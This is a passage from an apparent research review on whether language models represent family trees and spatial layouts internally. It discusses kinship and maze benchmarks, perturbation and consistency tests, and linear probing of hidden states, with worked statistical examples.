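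It is weaker evidence about what the models represent internally. A model that misreads the grid will fail even if it would otherwise build a good map, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that models may encode the maze without using it consistently. GPT-5-mini did equally well with both formats, but a score of about 30% hardly suggests a reliable map. Scoring also required an exact match to the reference route, and because the mazes contained loops, some valid routes may have been marked wrong. This applied to both formats, so it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as Gemini's.

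Li and colleagues also asked four questions about distances in a single prompt, with the last identical to the first. Gemini repeated its whole search for the last question, while Claude Haiku often referred to its earlier analysis and reused the distances. A model may repeat a calculation only because it treats each question as a request to show its work, so the repetition is again poor evidence about its hidden states.

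A model trained on small mazes did poorly on larger ones. Li and colleagues trained T5, an older and much smaller language model, on 8,000 mazes of 5×5 squares. It solved 81% of new 5×5 mazes but only 9% of 9×9 mazes. Mitchell expected the Othello network to have similar difficulty with a larger board.

### A family tree on the page

A model that reasons in writing can use all its layers again for each step, and the text serves as memory. Once the model has written "Ana is Carl's mother", it no longer has to work out how Ana is related to Carl through Ben.

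In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of reasoning, with two models that lack this training. They generated families of 10, 20 and 40 people, named P0, P1 and so on, and gave the models the parent and child relations in shuffled order. To find the grandsons, for example, a model had to fill in a table with a row and a column for every person, marking each pair in which one is the other's grandson. For a family of ten, the model had to judge 100 ordered pairs, which tests much more of the family than a single question does.

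So and colleagues scored the answers by F1, which is 1 for a perfect answer and falls with both missed relations and false ones. These are DeepSeek-R1's averages over 100 families of each size:

| People in the family | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a sister? | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Grandsons | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Aunts | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Paternal great-aunts | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

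GPT-4o scored 0.07 on questions about grandsons in families of 10 and 0 in families of 20. DeepSeek-V3, the other comparison model, scored 0.18 and 0.003. More reasoning effort also helped GPT-5 on StepGame.

The zeros for 40 people are misleading because So and colleagues gave a score of 0 to any answer that broke off or had the wrong shape. The failures included cut-off reasoning and incomplete tables. A table for 40 people has 1,600 entries, while the question about sisters needs only 40. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.89 on that question, so it could still work out at least some of the family relationships.

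The low scores for great-aunts, which So and colleagues attribute to the more complex logic, may also come from a mismatch in definitions. In ordinary English, a paternal great-aunt is any great-aunt on the father's side. Their formal definition counts the sisters of both grandfathers, including the mother's father, and leaves out the sisters of the father's mother. The sample prompt for grandsons does not define the relation. If the prompt for great-aunts doesn't either, DeepSeek-R1 may have lost points for using the usual meaning.

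In an excerpt printed by So and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 reasons about a family of ten. The model first lists the stated facts, then goes through the people one by one, listing each person's parents and children. It infers that P2 and P9 are a couple because they have the same four children, though the puzzle doesn't state this and the question doesn't require it. From this record, it works out that P0 has three grandsons, because P0's children are P4 and P9, P4 has no children, and P9 has three sons.

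A system that builds a picture of the family should work this way, assembling the family first and then using the result for every question. The record also contains a relation that is useless for the task, as a picture of a family would. Oddly, DeepSeek-R1 writes out its plan, to find everyone's children and then those children's sons, only after it has listed the children. So and colleagues ask how it came to list them before it had the plan. The visible text may leave out part of what determines the next step.

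Asking a model to reason in writing doesn't always help. In MentalMap, telling models to think step by step raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43% on changes of viewpoint in English (the 26% in the table above is the average of the two). It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 15. At level 5, it often broke the answer format. The share of Mistral-7B's answers that contained a usable graph fell from 70% to 7%, but this drop doesn't measure how well the model represented the room.

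Pan and colleagues predict that a separate space for notes would raise the average score at level 3 from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, and would barely affect levels 0 to 2. That prediction is reasonable if memory is the main problem. But step-by-step reasoning already gives a model room for notes, and its mixed effects suggest that many models are bad at choosing what to write down or at using it.

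Children with pencil and paper have a related difficulty. *Schoolchildren's Spatial Reasoning* reports experiments in which 348 children aged eight to twelve judged conclusions about the positions of clothes. Those who could take notes drew the items in order without being told to. Yet the children strongly preferred to consider a single arrangement, even when others also mattered, and limited working memory could not fully explain their answers. People don't have to remember a layout they have drawn, but they still have to think of looking for another.

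These studies did not test the strongest models available in late 2026. Sun and Kazakov used small or older models such as GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues used four inexpensive ones, and the newest in MentalMap include light versions such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their error rates are useful for comparing kinds of puzzle but don't show the limits of current models. GPT-5.4's results on CLUTRR, from early 2026, better reflect current models, and its performance still declines on long chains despite written reasoning.

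### Does the written tree count?

If a model solves a family puzzle only after writing out the tree, it is debatable whether the model has a world model. One can argue that it does, because the written tree mirrors the relations in the family and the model uses it to answer. When Chen and Ma corrected GPT-5.4's written steps, its final answers improved, which supports the claim that the model uses what it writes. Similarly, people who draw a family tree before answering don't understand the family any less than people who answer without one.

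The opposing argument is that written reasoning is outside the model. Each written step may require only one familiar rule, such as the one for a brother's mother, and a series of such steps can produce a complete family tree even if the hidden states never represent all of it. On this view, DeepSeek-R1 has an internal model of the family only in the sense that GPT-3 did when it passed the family's facts to a solver.

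Part of this disagreement is about whether "internal" means inside the language model alone or inside the system made up of the model and its text. The comparison with a solver understates what DeepSeek-R1 did, because nobody gave it rules for families or told it to record parents and children. It had to connect facts about P2's and P9's children in its hidden states before it could write that the two are a couple. A correct written tree is therefore good evidence that the model can combine a few relations internally at each step, but weak evidence that it ever represents the whole family at once.

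Testing whether a model relies on its written tree is easier. A researcher could change one line in the tree, so that P7 is P9's daughter instead of her son, and let the model continue. If P7 disappears from the list of P0's grandsons, the model used the line. If P7 stays, the model may not have used the tree, or it may have used the original sentences to correct the mistake. The researcher could distinguish these two explanations by removing the original sentences before the model continues.

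## Perturbation and consistency tests

Changing the names or sentence order in a family puzzle doesn't change how the people are related, so a system that answers from the relations should do equally well on the original and changed versions. Perturbation tests check this by comparing a model's answers to versions of a puzzle that differ in wording, names, numbers or order but require the same reasoning. Consistency tests keep the text fixed and vary the question. Researchers ask about many pairs of people or objects and check whether all the answers could be true of a single family or layout.

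If accuracy differs between versions by more than chance would explain, something besides the relations affects the answers. The change could have disrupted how the model reads the facts, combines them or produces the right word, and the gap alone doesn't show which. Equal accuracy proves little by itself because, for example, a shortcut based on the relation words will work just as well with new names.

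Small gaps are also easy to overinterpret. On the blood-relation puzzles in *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 42.5% before the sentences were shuffled and 35.8% after. But adding an irrelevant sentence raised its score by 2.7 points. *RiddleBench* suggests that the extra sentence disrupted a brittle habit and forced better reasoning. Chance variation is a simpler explanation, and it could also account for some of the drop from shuffling. Jwa and colleagues found stronger evidence of an order effect when they shuffled CLUTRR facts, because all seven of their models did worse.

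### How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, gave language models a very short family puzzle:

> Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have?

The puzzle assumes that all the siblings share both parents. The girls in the family are then Alice and her M sisters, and each brother has all of them as sisters, so the answer is M + 1. The number of brothers doesn't matter. Nezhurina and colleagues used four versions:

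| Version | Alice has | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

They posed each version at least 30 times with each of several prompts. The journal version of the study, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), gives average success rates of 58.9% for GPT-4o, 50.7% for Claude 3 Opus and 48.0% for GPT-4. The other conventional models it tested, all from 2023 and 2024, averaged below 40%, and many never answered correctly.

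Accuracy varied widely between versions of the puzzle, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. When models failed, their most common answer was M, the number of sisters Alice has in the puzzle. On the hard versions, the most frequent answer is therefore wrong, so sampling many answers and choosing the most frequent one doesn't help.

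Besides using different numbers, two of the four versions mention brothers first and two mention sisters first, and only one version has a single brother. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their versions lack diversity, and four are too few to show which difference matters. But with 60 trials per version, chance can't explain a swing from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so something besides the family relations had a large effect on GPT-4's answers.

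### The control questions

A model might fail because it can't handle siblings, can't tell from "she" that Alice is a girl, or can't add. Nezhurina and colleagues tested these possibilities by keeping the first sentence and changing the question:

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | N |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | N + M |
| How many girls are there in total? | M + 1 |

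Most models did well on all three, including some that had never solved the original, and the large swings mostly disappeared. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models can perform every basic operation the puzzle needs but don't reliably recognize its structure.

The first two controls support this only weakly, because a model can pass one by copying a number from the text and the other by adding the two numbers in it. The question about girls is more informative, since it has the same answer as the original. Models counted Alice when asked about girls but left her out when asked about her brother's sisters. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes the failure to the need to change Alice's role from the person who has sisters to one of someone else's sisters. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake on CLUTRR when it failed to reverse a stated relation. The question about girls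 is still an imperfect control, because the words "in total" could prompt the model to count everyone.

Although the puzzle already calls Alice "she", adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised the average success rate, with especially clear gains for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. Success rates still varied widely between versions of the puzzle. Most models could count Alice among the girls in the control question, so they evidently had the information but didn't always use it.

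### Cousins, colleagues and later models

The harder version is about cousins. Alice has M sisters and N brothers. Her mother has two brothers and a childless sister, who has X nephews and nieces. Her father has two sisters and a brother, who has K children and Y nephews and nieces. How many cousins does Alice's sister have?

Alice and her siblings number M + N + 1, and they are included in both X and Y. Subtracting them leaves the cousins on each side, and the uncle's own children have to be added on the father's side:

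cousins = (X − (M + N + 1)) + (Y − (M + N + 1) + K)

With one sister, one brother, X = 6, Y = 5 and K = 2, the answer is (6 − 3) + (5 − 3 + 2) = 7. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged below 20% accuracy on this puzzle, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was nearly always right.

The original puzzle became public in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved it almost every time. It did much worse on a similar puzzle that was not yet public. In it, Alice and Bob are sister and brother, Alice has three sisters, Bob has six brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has (seven, because Bob is one of them). Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original puzzle was in the model's training data. To show that this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original. Its score rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%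 on most versions, but it still did poorly on the puzzle about Alice and Bob. A model can therefore stay accurate when the numbers change just by learning to add one to the number of sisters.

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on other puzzles instead of the two sibling puzzles. One has the same structure but is about friends. Alice has some male and some female friends, everyone is friends with everyone else, and the question is how many female friends one of the men has. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 58.8% and o1-mini 52.9%, well above conventional models. But DeepSeek-R1's score fell from nearly 100% with one female friend to about 20% with six, although it scores 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of much harder math problems. The score of OpenAI's o3-mini varied little on this puzzle, but it dropped from above 90% to below 10% on one about two overlapping circles of colleagues. Only one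 number changes between versions of that puzzle, so sentence order can't explain the drop.

GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini all did well when the correct answer was 2 and badly when it was 5 or 7. The relations don't explain this, since adding one to six is no harder than adding one to one. A person picturing a specific family might find two girls easier to keep in mind than seven, but that small difference should hardly matter to a model that can write out its reasoning.

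*OpenThoughts* (2025) found that models trained on the written reasoning of stronger models also did better on average than conventional models, but their scores still varied widely between versions of the friends puzzle. The reasoning models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results are mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do.

### Families described in invented words

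Thomas Pashby of Middlebury College tested newer models with a much larger set of matched puzzles. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, generated 500 small families and described each one twice. One description uses ordinary words. In one of the families, Julia and Ben are siblings, Ben is a parent of Eric, and the question is how Julia is related to Eric. The other description first defines some invented words:

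- nuk(x, y): x is a parent of y
- wug(x, y): x and y are siblings
- tor(x, y): x and y are married

It then gives the facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both versions state everyone's gender in plain English, and the answer to both is "aunt". The text defines "nuk", so the model only has to apply the definition.

Four models answered directly, with no visible working. The first three columns are in percent or percentage points, and the last two give the number of families that the model got right in only one of the versions:

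| | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap | Right only in ordinary words | Right only in invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 203 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 | 135 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 | 64 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 | 32 | 5 |

Because each family appears in both versions, an unusually hard family can't produce a gap by chance in one group of puzzles. Qwen3.8-27B got 120 families right in both versions and 152 wrong in both. These 272 families provide no evidence about which version is easier. The gap comes from the other 228:

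(203 − 25) / 500 = 0.356, or 35.6 percentage points

If the wording made no difference, each of the 228 would be equally likely to fall on either side. We would expect about 114 on each, with a standard deviation of √228 / 2, or about 7.5. The actual count of 203 is almost 12 standard deviations above that. Pashby used the exact version of this calculation, called McNemar's test, and got a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³⁶ for a split at least this uneven. Even for Qwen3.8-Max, which split 32 to 5, the probability is less than 1 in 100,000.

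The test shows a real gap in accuracy between ordinary and invented words, but it doesn't show that the gap is in reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B gave an answer outside the 15 permitted relations for 106 families in ordinary words and 247 in invented words. Pashby counted all of these as wrong. Some were real mistakes, but others were answers like "grandchild", which is correct except that the task requires "grandson" or "granddaughter". Among permitted answers only, accuracy was 82.0% in ordinary words and 57.3% in invented ones, though this comparison is also flawed because the two percentages cover different families. The other three models almost always gave a permitted answer, so answers outside the list can't explain their gaps.

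The size of the gap also depends on the relation. These are the differences in percentage points, where a positive number means that the model did better with ordinary words:

| Relation asked about | Families | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandchildren | 68 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Relatives such as aunts, nephews and cousins | 168 | 41.7 | 19.6 | 17.3 | 0.0 |
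| Great-aunts and great-uncles | 66 | −4.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| Relatives by marriage | 198 | 50.5 | 32.3 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The 66 questions about great-aunts and great-uncles account for 21 of the 27 families in Qwen3.8-Max's net loss. On the other 434 questions, it got 428 right in ordinary words and 422 in invented words, a difference that could easily be chance, so it would be misleading to describe the model as generally sensitive to wording. Qwen3.8-27B had only a small net loss on the great-aunt and great-uncle questions because it got almost none of them right even in ordinary words.

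In one example, Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the question is how Adam is related to Iris. With ordinary words, all four models answered "son-in-law". With invented words, three answered "husband" and one "brother-in-law". Adam is Kevin's husband, so those three models may have used one of the facts correctly but answered a question about the wrong person. As Pashby notes, a single example can't show which errors are typical.

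The invented version is also longer, presents the facts in logical notation, and may list them in a different order. The grammar of "Ben is a parent of Eric" shows who the parent is, whereas a model reading nuk(Ben, Eric) has to check the definition. Pashby therefore attributes the gap to all these changes together, not to the vocabulary alone. A third version with ordinary words in the same notation, such as parent(Ben, Eric), would help separate their effects. If models did well on that version, the unfamiliar words would be the main obstacle.

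### Room to reason and a list of answers

Pashby also let the models reason before answering, for up to 512 word pieces. The percentages for ordinary and invented words are separated by a slash:

| | Reasoning switched off | Up to 512 word pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2 / 39.8 | 83.6 / 84.8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 97.8 / 82.4 | 99.8 / 98.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 / 86.2 | 99.6 / 99.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 / 93.0 | 96.8 / 95.4 |

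With enough room, all the accuracy gaps between ordinary and invented words nearly vanish. In the three smaller models, they shrink because accuracy with invented words rises sharply, not because accuracy with ordinary words falls.

With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B scored higher in this first experiment than in the earlier table. About 40% of their answers ran to several lines, so the models were often reasoning in the answer itself. Pashby noticed this and reran both models with a limit of 16 tokens and an instruction to give only the relation, which produced the direct answers reported above. Researchers who switch off a model's reasoning mode should check that it isn't still reasoning in its answers.

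When limited to 32 tokens of reasoning, all four models did worse on invented words than with reasoning switched off, perhaps because they had to stop partway through.

In a separate experiment, with reasoning mode off, Pashby added unrelated people to the families and tried three instructions. The first asked for the relation in English, the second also listed the 15 permitted answers, and the third assigned a letter to each relation and asked for the letter.

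| | Instruction | Ordinary words | Invented words | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | No list | 92.0 | 56.4 | 35.6 |
| | List of answers | 95.6 | 91.6 | 4.0 |
| | Letters | 99.4 | 99.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | No list | 61.2 | 49.6 | 11.6 |
| | List of answers | 78.8 | 88.6 | −9.8 |
| | Letters | 87.2 | 89.0 | −1.8 |

For Gemma 4 31B, printing the list raised accuracy in invented words by 35 points. The list contains no information about the family, and a blind guess among 15 answers is right only about 7% of the time. The model must therefore have been able to work out the right relation from the invented facts in many of the cases it got wrong without the list. The list may have helped it find the word for a relation it had already worked out, or seeing "aunt" and "son-in-law" may have prompted it to translate the invented words into English before combining them.

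The list reversed the gap for Qwen3.8-27B, which then did better with invented words than with ordinary ones. Pashby doesn't identify a cause, but the reversal shows that familiar words don't always make these puzzles easier for a model.

### Could one family fit all the answers?

A researcher can also look for contradictions among a model's own answers. Suppose a model answers three questions about the same text as follows:

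1. Ana is Ben's mother.
2. Ben is Carl's father.
3. Ana is Carl's sister.

Any two of these answers can be true together, but not all three. If Ana is Carl's sister, they have the same father (ignoring half-siblings), and he is Ben if the second answer is true. But if the first answer is also true, Ben is Ana's son, so he would have to be his own mother's father. We can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong without seeing the text. The same method works for objects in a row. If A is left of B and B is left of C, then C can't be between A and B.

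Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, applied this idea to 12 models. They asked about every pair in a set, one pair per prompt, and let the models reason in writing. For questions about the order of events or the positions of places, they drew each answer as an arrow, such as from the earlier event to the later one. A loop of arrows is a contradiction. Their inconsistency score is the number of arrows that must be reversed to leave a single order, divided by the number of pairs. Since they asked about each pair in both directions, a model that always called the first-named event the earlier one would score 100%. Finding the smallest number of reversals is very hard for large sets, so the published scores may be somewhat too high.

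This measure of pure contradiction covers only real dates and places. DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.5% on the birth dates of 20 historical figures and about 1% or less on the positions of American cities, while some smaller models scored above 80% on the cities. Models can answer these questions from stored knowledge, so the scores are weak evidence about whether they build a world model from a text.

The fictional map and the family tree are relational puzzles, but there Lin and colleagues counted errors against the stated facts. That is a different measure, because a model could misread one fact and then answer every question consistently about the wrong family. The map had 20 places, described in three ways: by coordinates, by each place's distance and direction from one central place, or by a chain leading from each place to the next. In the map columns, the first percentage is for east and west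 and the second for north and south. Lower is better throughout:

| | Coordinates | From one central place | Chain | Family tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 4.7 / 3.7 | 72.7 / 72.2 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 26.7 / 26.2 | 9.8 |
| o4-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 / 30.1 | 61.7 / 44.0 | 76.2 / 76.9 | 68.6 |

GPT-4o scored perfectly when it only had to compare coordinates and very poorly when it had to add up a chain. The three descriptions require different amounts of calculation, so this isn't a clean perturbation test. It does show that a high score on a map in one format is weak evidence that a model can assemble the map from another.

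The family tree has 11 people in four generations, defined by ten facts. That gives 110 ordered pairs, but the published percentages fit a total of 102. The other eight pairs have relationships, such as great-uncle, that aren't among the permitted answers. If the total is 102, o4-mini made two errors and GPT-4o made 14. DeepSeek-R1's errors included calling one man, E, the great-grandfather of Z and the grandmother of X. No family could satisfy both answers, since E would have to be both male and female.

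Some of the other errors may come from an ambiguity in the puzzle. E is F's husband, C is E's son and A is F's daughter, but nothing in the text establishes that C and A share a parent, so they could be stepsiblings. Lin and colleagues treat them as brother and sister, and a model that didn't would lose points on many pairs. Most errors concerned in-laws or gender, and the doubtful cases in CLUTRR also often involve in-laws.

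Contradictory answers don't prove that a model had no picture of the family. Each prompt asked about only one pair, so the model had to start again and could have built a complete but slightly different family each time. Lin and colleagues also found errors late in the reasoning, where a model asked how A relates to B would sometimes work out how B relates to A and then fail to reverse the result. Asking all the questions in one conversation would make the model less likely to build a different family for each answer, but it could then keep its answers consistent by rereading them.

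Perfect consistency alone wouldn't prove much. A model that always put the alphabetically earlier name further west would never contradict itself, but its answers wouldn't depend on the map. Consistency tests also need to check whether the answers are correct, or at least whether they change when the facts do.

Lin and colleagues also gave models contradictory directions and let them reply that no layout was possible. Trying to build the layout should reveal the contradiction. The reasoning model o4-mini detected 99% of the contradictions, DeepSeek-R1 58% and GPT-4o 15%. To rule out a general tendency to report contradictions, one would also need to know how often each model reported one when the directions were consistent.

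### What could lie behind a gap

One explanation is that the model has no representation of the relations and only links words to answers. GPT-4's swings on the Alice puzzle fit this explanation well, and *Comprehension Without Competence* concludes that models fall back on memorized patterns that work in one direction. But the explanation is hard to reconcile with Gemma 4 31B's score of 91.6% on families described in invented words, which it reached once it could see the possible answers. To get those answers from memorized links between kinship words, the model would first have to connect "nuk" and "wug" with their definitions and keep track of who is related to whom, and how.

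A weaker version of this explanation remains possible, in which the model translates "nuk" into "parent" and then relies on what it has learned about how people use that word. Pashby considers this plausible and connects it with the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea of material inference, in which an inference, such as the step from a parent's sister to an aunt, is good because of what its terms mean and not because of its logical form. On this view, a model that needs familiar words may still understand families, but its understanding depends on the vocabulary. Pashby tried to test this by telling the models not to translate into familiar language, but they translated anyway.

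The gap could also arise because the model reads the invented words unreliably but combines relations well. The large effect of the answer list suggests that the model may also have trouble producing the answer. Pashby replies that translating the invented words is part of solving the puzzle, so a model that does it unreliably is sensitive to presentation, however well it reasons afterward. That is true of the model's overall performance, but where the failure occurs matters a great deal for judging whether the model has a world model. A researcher could narrow down where it fails by having the model restate each invented fact in English and passing the result to a symbolic solver, much as Yang and colleagues did with ordinary stories.

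Finally, the models may resemble people, who also reason better about familiar things. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, most people fail to test a rule about letters and numbers correctly, but many succeed when a rule of the same form is about who may drink alcohol. Pashby cites a 2024 paper by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues, "Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks". But the people in Phillips's experiments learned to apply a structure to new symbols after only a few puzzles.

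Pashby tested only models, so the 500 pairs don't show how large the gap would be for people. It would probably depend on conditions. Someone with paper and enough time could write "parent" next to every "nuk" and lose almost no accuracy, much as the models did when they had room to reason. Under time pressure, people might well show a gap of 10 or 20 points, and a similar gap in a model would then be no reason to conclude that the model lacks a picture of the family. People would be less likely to match GPT-4's results on the Alice puzzle, which Nezhurina and colleagues consider easy for adults and arguably for children. It is difficult to imagine a person who reliably solves it for four brothers and one sister but almost never for four sisters and one brother.

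## Reading family trees and layouts from hidden states

A model's answers alone often don't show where it went wrong, so researchers also look for the family or layout in its hidden states. They usually use a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the hidden-state values. If the probe works on stories it was not trained on, the hidden states contain information about the family or layout. Researchers disagree about how much more this result shows.

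### How a linear probe works

Suppose we want to know whether a model represents where the fork is in puzzles like the one about the cup, the plate and the fork. The procedure is:

1. Generate several thousand stories and note where the fork is from the cup in each. In the original puzzle, it is one step right and one step down, or (1, −1).
2. Run the model on each story and save its hidden state for the word "fork" at one layer.
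3. Find the weights that best turn the saved states into positions.
4. Apply the same weights to new stories and compare the results with the true positions.
5. Repeat for the other layers.

A word's hidden state contains no information from later words, so researchers read the state at the last object named in the text, or at a name when it comes up again in the question.

For the horizontal position *x*, the probe multiplies each of the *d* numbers in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

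*x̂* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + ... + *w*_*d* *h*_*d* + *b*

A standard method called ridge regression picks the weights that minimize

Σ(*x* − *x̂*)² + λΣ*w*²

The first sum is the squared error over all the training stories. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit quirks of those stories. The vertical position needs its own weights. For a family tree, the target can be a person's generation, or the probe can score each possible relation and pick the one with the highest score.

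A hidden state in a small language model may have 3,072 numbers, so the probe has 3,072 weights. If the probe is trained on fewer stories than it has weights, it can usually fit any set of positions almost perfectly, including random ones. Only its performance on new stories is therefore evidence that the hidden states encode the positions.

The usual measure of that performance is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(*x* − *x̂*)² / Σ(*x* − *x̄*)²

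Here *x̄* is the average true position. Take five new stories:

| Story | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Probe's output | −1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The squared errors add up to 0.75. Always guessing the average, 0, would give a total of 10, so R² is 1 − 0.75/10 = 0.925. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

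### Real places and the Kennedys

*Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), the best-known probing study, examines stored knowledge rather than puzzle solving. It gave the Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, one at a time, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. On places held back from training, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, and a nonlinear probe did hardly any better. For places within New York City, the linear probe reached only 0.36.

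Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that the model might have a separate feature for each country and no map at all. The probe could then learn from its training labels where each country is, and place every town at the center of the right one. To test this, they trained probes without any places from one country and then tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of places that the probe puts closer to a town's true location than it puts the town itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model itself represents the geometry.

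Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the test with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to occur near it. No network processes the name in context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with about 0.88 for the smallest Llama-2 model. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 0.79. Using only the average location of each place's country as the prediction scored at least 0.96.

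So an R² of 0.9 mostly reflects information about which country a place is in. Within countries, the probe's latitudes correlated only weakly with the true ones (0.35, where 1 is perfect), and when Barenholtz held out whole continents, every kind of vector did worse than guessing the average. But the hidden states also contain some information about where places are within a country. After Barenholtz removed everything in the hidden states that indicated the country, a new probe could still partly order the places within it, with a correlation of about 0.55 for latitude.

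Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) applied a similar method to genealogy in *Generalization from Starvation*. They tested stored knowledge by asking models questions about the Kennedy family, and took the hidden state for the first person named in each question. They also tried something closer to a relational puzzle, an invented tree of the same shape that the prompt spelled out in sentences such as "Paul is a parent of John".

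For comparison, Baek and colleagues trained small networks to learn who descends from whom, representing each person with two numbers. The networks tended to arrange the tree so that all of a person's descendants lay within a cone extending from that person. After a suitable rotation, a person's descendants are those whose two numbers are both smaller than that person's. Baek and colleagues tested whether a simple transformation could turn Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states into representations that a small network could use in place of its own. The hidden states did better than random points for both trees.

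Gender was often the strongest component of the hidden states, followed by some information about generation. Generation was also among the features that Hinton's network learned in 1986. Models can usually infer gender from a first name, so finding it is little evidence that they represent the tree. For the Kennedys, even generation could come from word associations, since people born around the same time appear in texts about the same decades. Finding generation would be much more informative in the invented tree, where the name "Paul" doesn't indicate that he is a grandfather, but Baek and colleagues don't say whether they found it there. They had not worked out how the models handle relations such as uncle and brother-in-law, which the models were bad at when they couldn't reason in writing.

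### The relation in a single sentence

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked in hidden states for layouts that exist only in the prompt. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Every sentence followed the template "The cup is above the table", using one of six relations (above, below, left, right, in front and behind) and a list of 61 household objects that includes "lamp" twice. They saved the hidden state at the second object, just before the period, and trained a probe to name the relation from it. They kept a tenth of the objects out of training and used them only in the test.

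The linear probe was right almost every time at all three reported layers, whereas guessing would be right about one time in six. A nonlinear probe did no better than the linear one.

Tehenan and colleagues then asked whether the relations are arranged as they are in space. The probe's weights for each relation form an arrow in the space of hidden states. If the model has something like a layout, the arrows for "above" and "below" should point in opposite directions. These are the angles, in degrees, by which each pair missed being exactly opposite at layer 24. (The published figures only make sense if one arrow of each pair was reversed before the comparison, so 0 is a perfect result and 90 means unrelated.)

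| | In the full hidden state | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 63 | 12 |
| Left and right | 15 | 5 |
| In front and behind | 84 | 6 |

The projection keeps only the few directions along which the arrows differ most. All three pairs are close to opposite in that reduced space, but only left and right are in the full hidden state. In Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, even left and right were 80 degrees from opposite at one layer before the projection, and 11 degrees from opposite after it.

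One harmless explanation for the difference is that all the arrows share a component, perhaps one for spatial relations in general, which the projection removes. But a projection fitted to six arrows may make them look more regular than they are. Running the same procedure on six words of another kind would show how much of the pattern comes from the method.

The results for diagonals are similar. Tehenan and colleagues averaged the hidden states for sentences in which one object is diagonally above and to the right of another, and compared the result with the sum of the averages for "above" and "right". For the four diagonals in a plane, the two directions differed by 6 degrees on average after projection and by 67 degrees in the full hidden state. When they included front and back, the projected differences ranged from 4 to 34 degrees. Six degrees is a good match but not a remarkable one,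 because in a plane, a direction picked at random between "above" and "right" would be only about 22 degrees from the midpoint on average.

It is also unclear how much this has to do with layouts. To get "above" from "The cup is above the table", a probe needs only a trace of a word the model read two words earlier. The diagonal sentences presumably name both directions, so the sum may just reflect traces of two words. In the cup puzzle, by contrast, no sentence states that the cup is above and to the left of the fork. Tehenan and colleagues give an example with two sentences, in which a cup is above a table and a book is left of the cup, but they report no accuracy for the relation between the book and the table. Their near-perfect probe therefore shows that the model carries a stated relation forward to the object, but doesn't test whether the model combines two stated relations.

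They also report that the objects' hidden states cluster by position, with about 78% falling in a cluster with the right label. This is puzzling for the first object. In "The cup is above the table", the model computes the hidden state for "cup" before it processes "above", so that state can't depend on the relation. The states must come from longer texts or from a later point in the sentence, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

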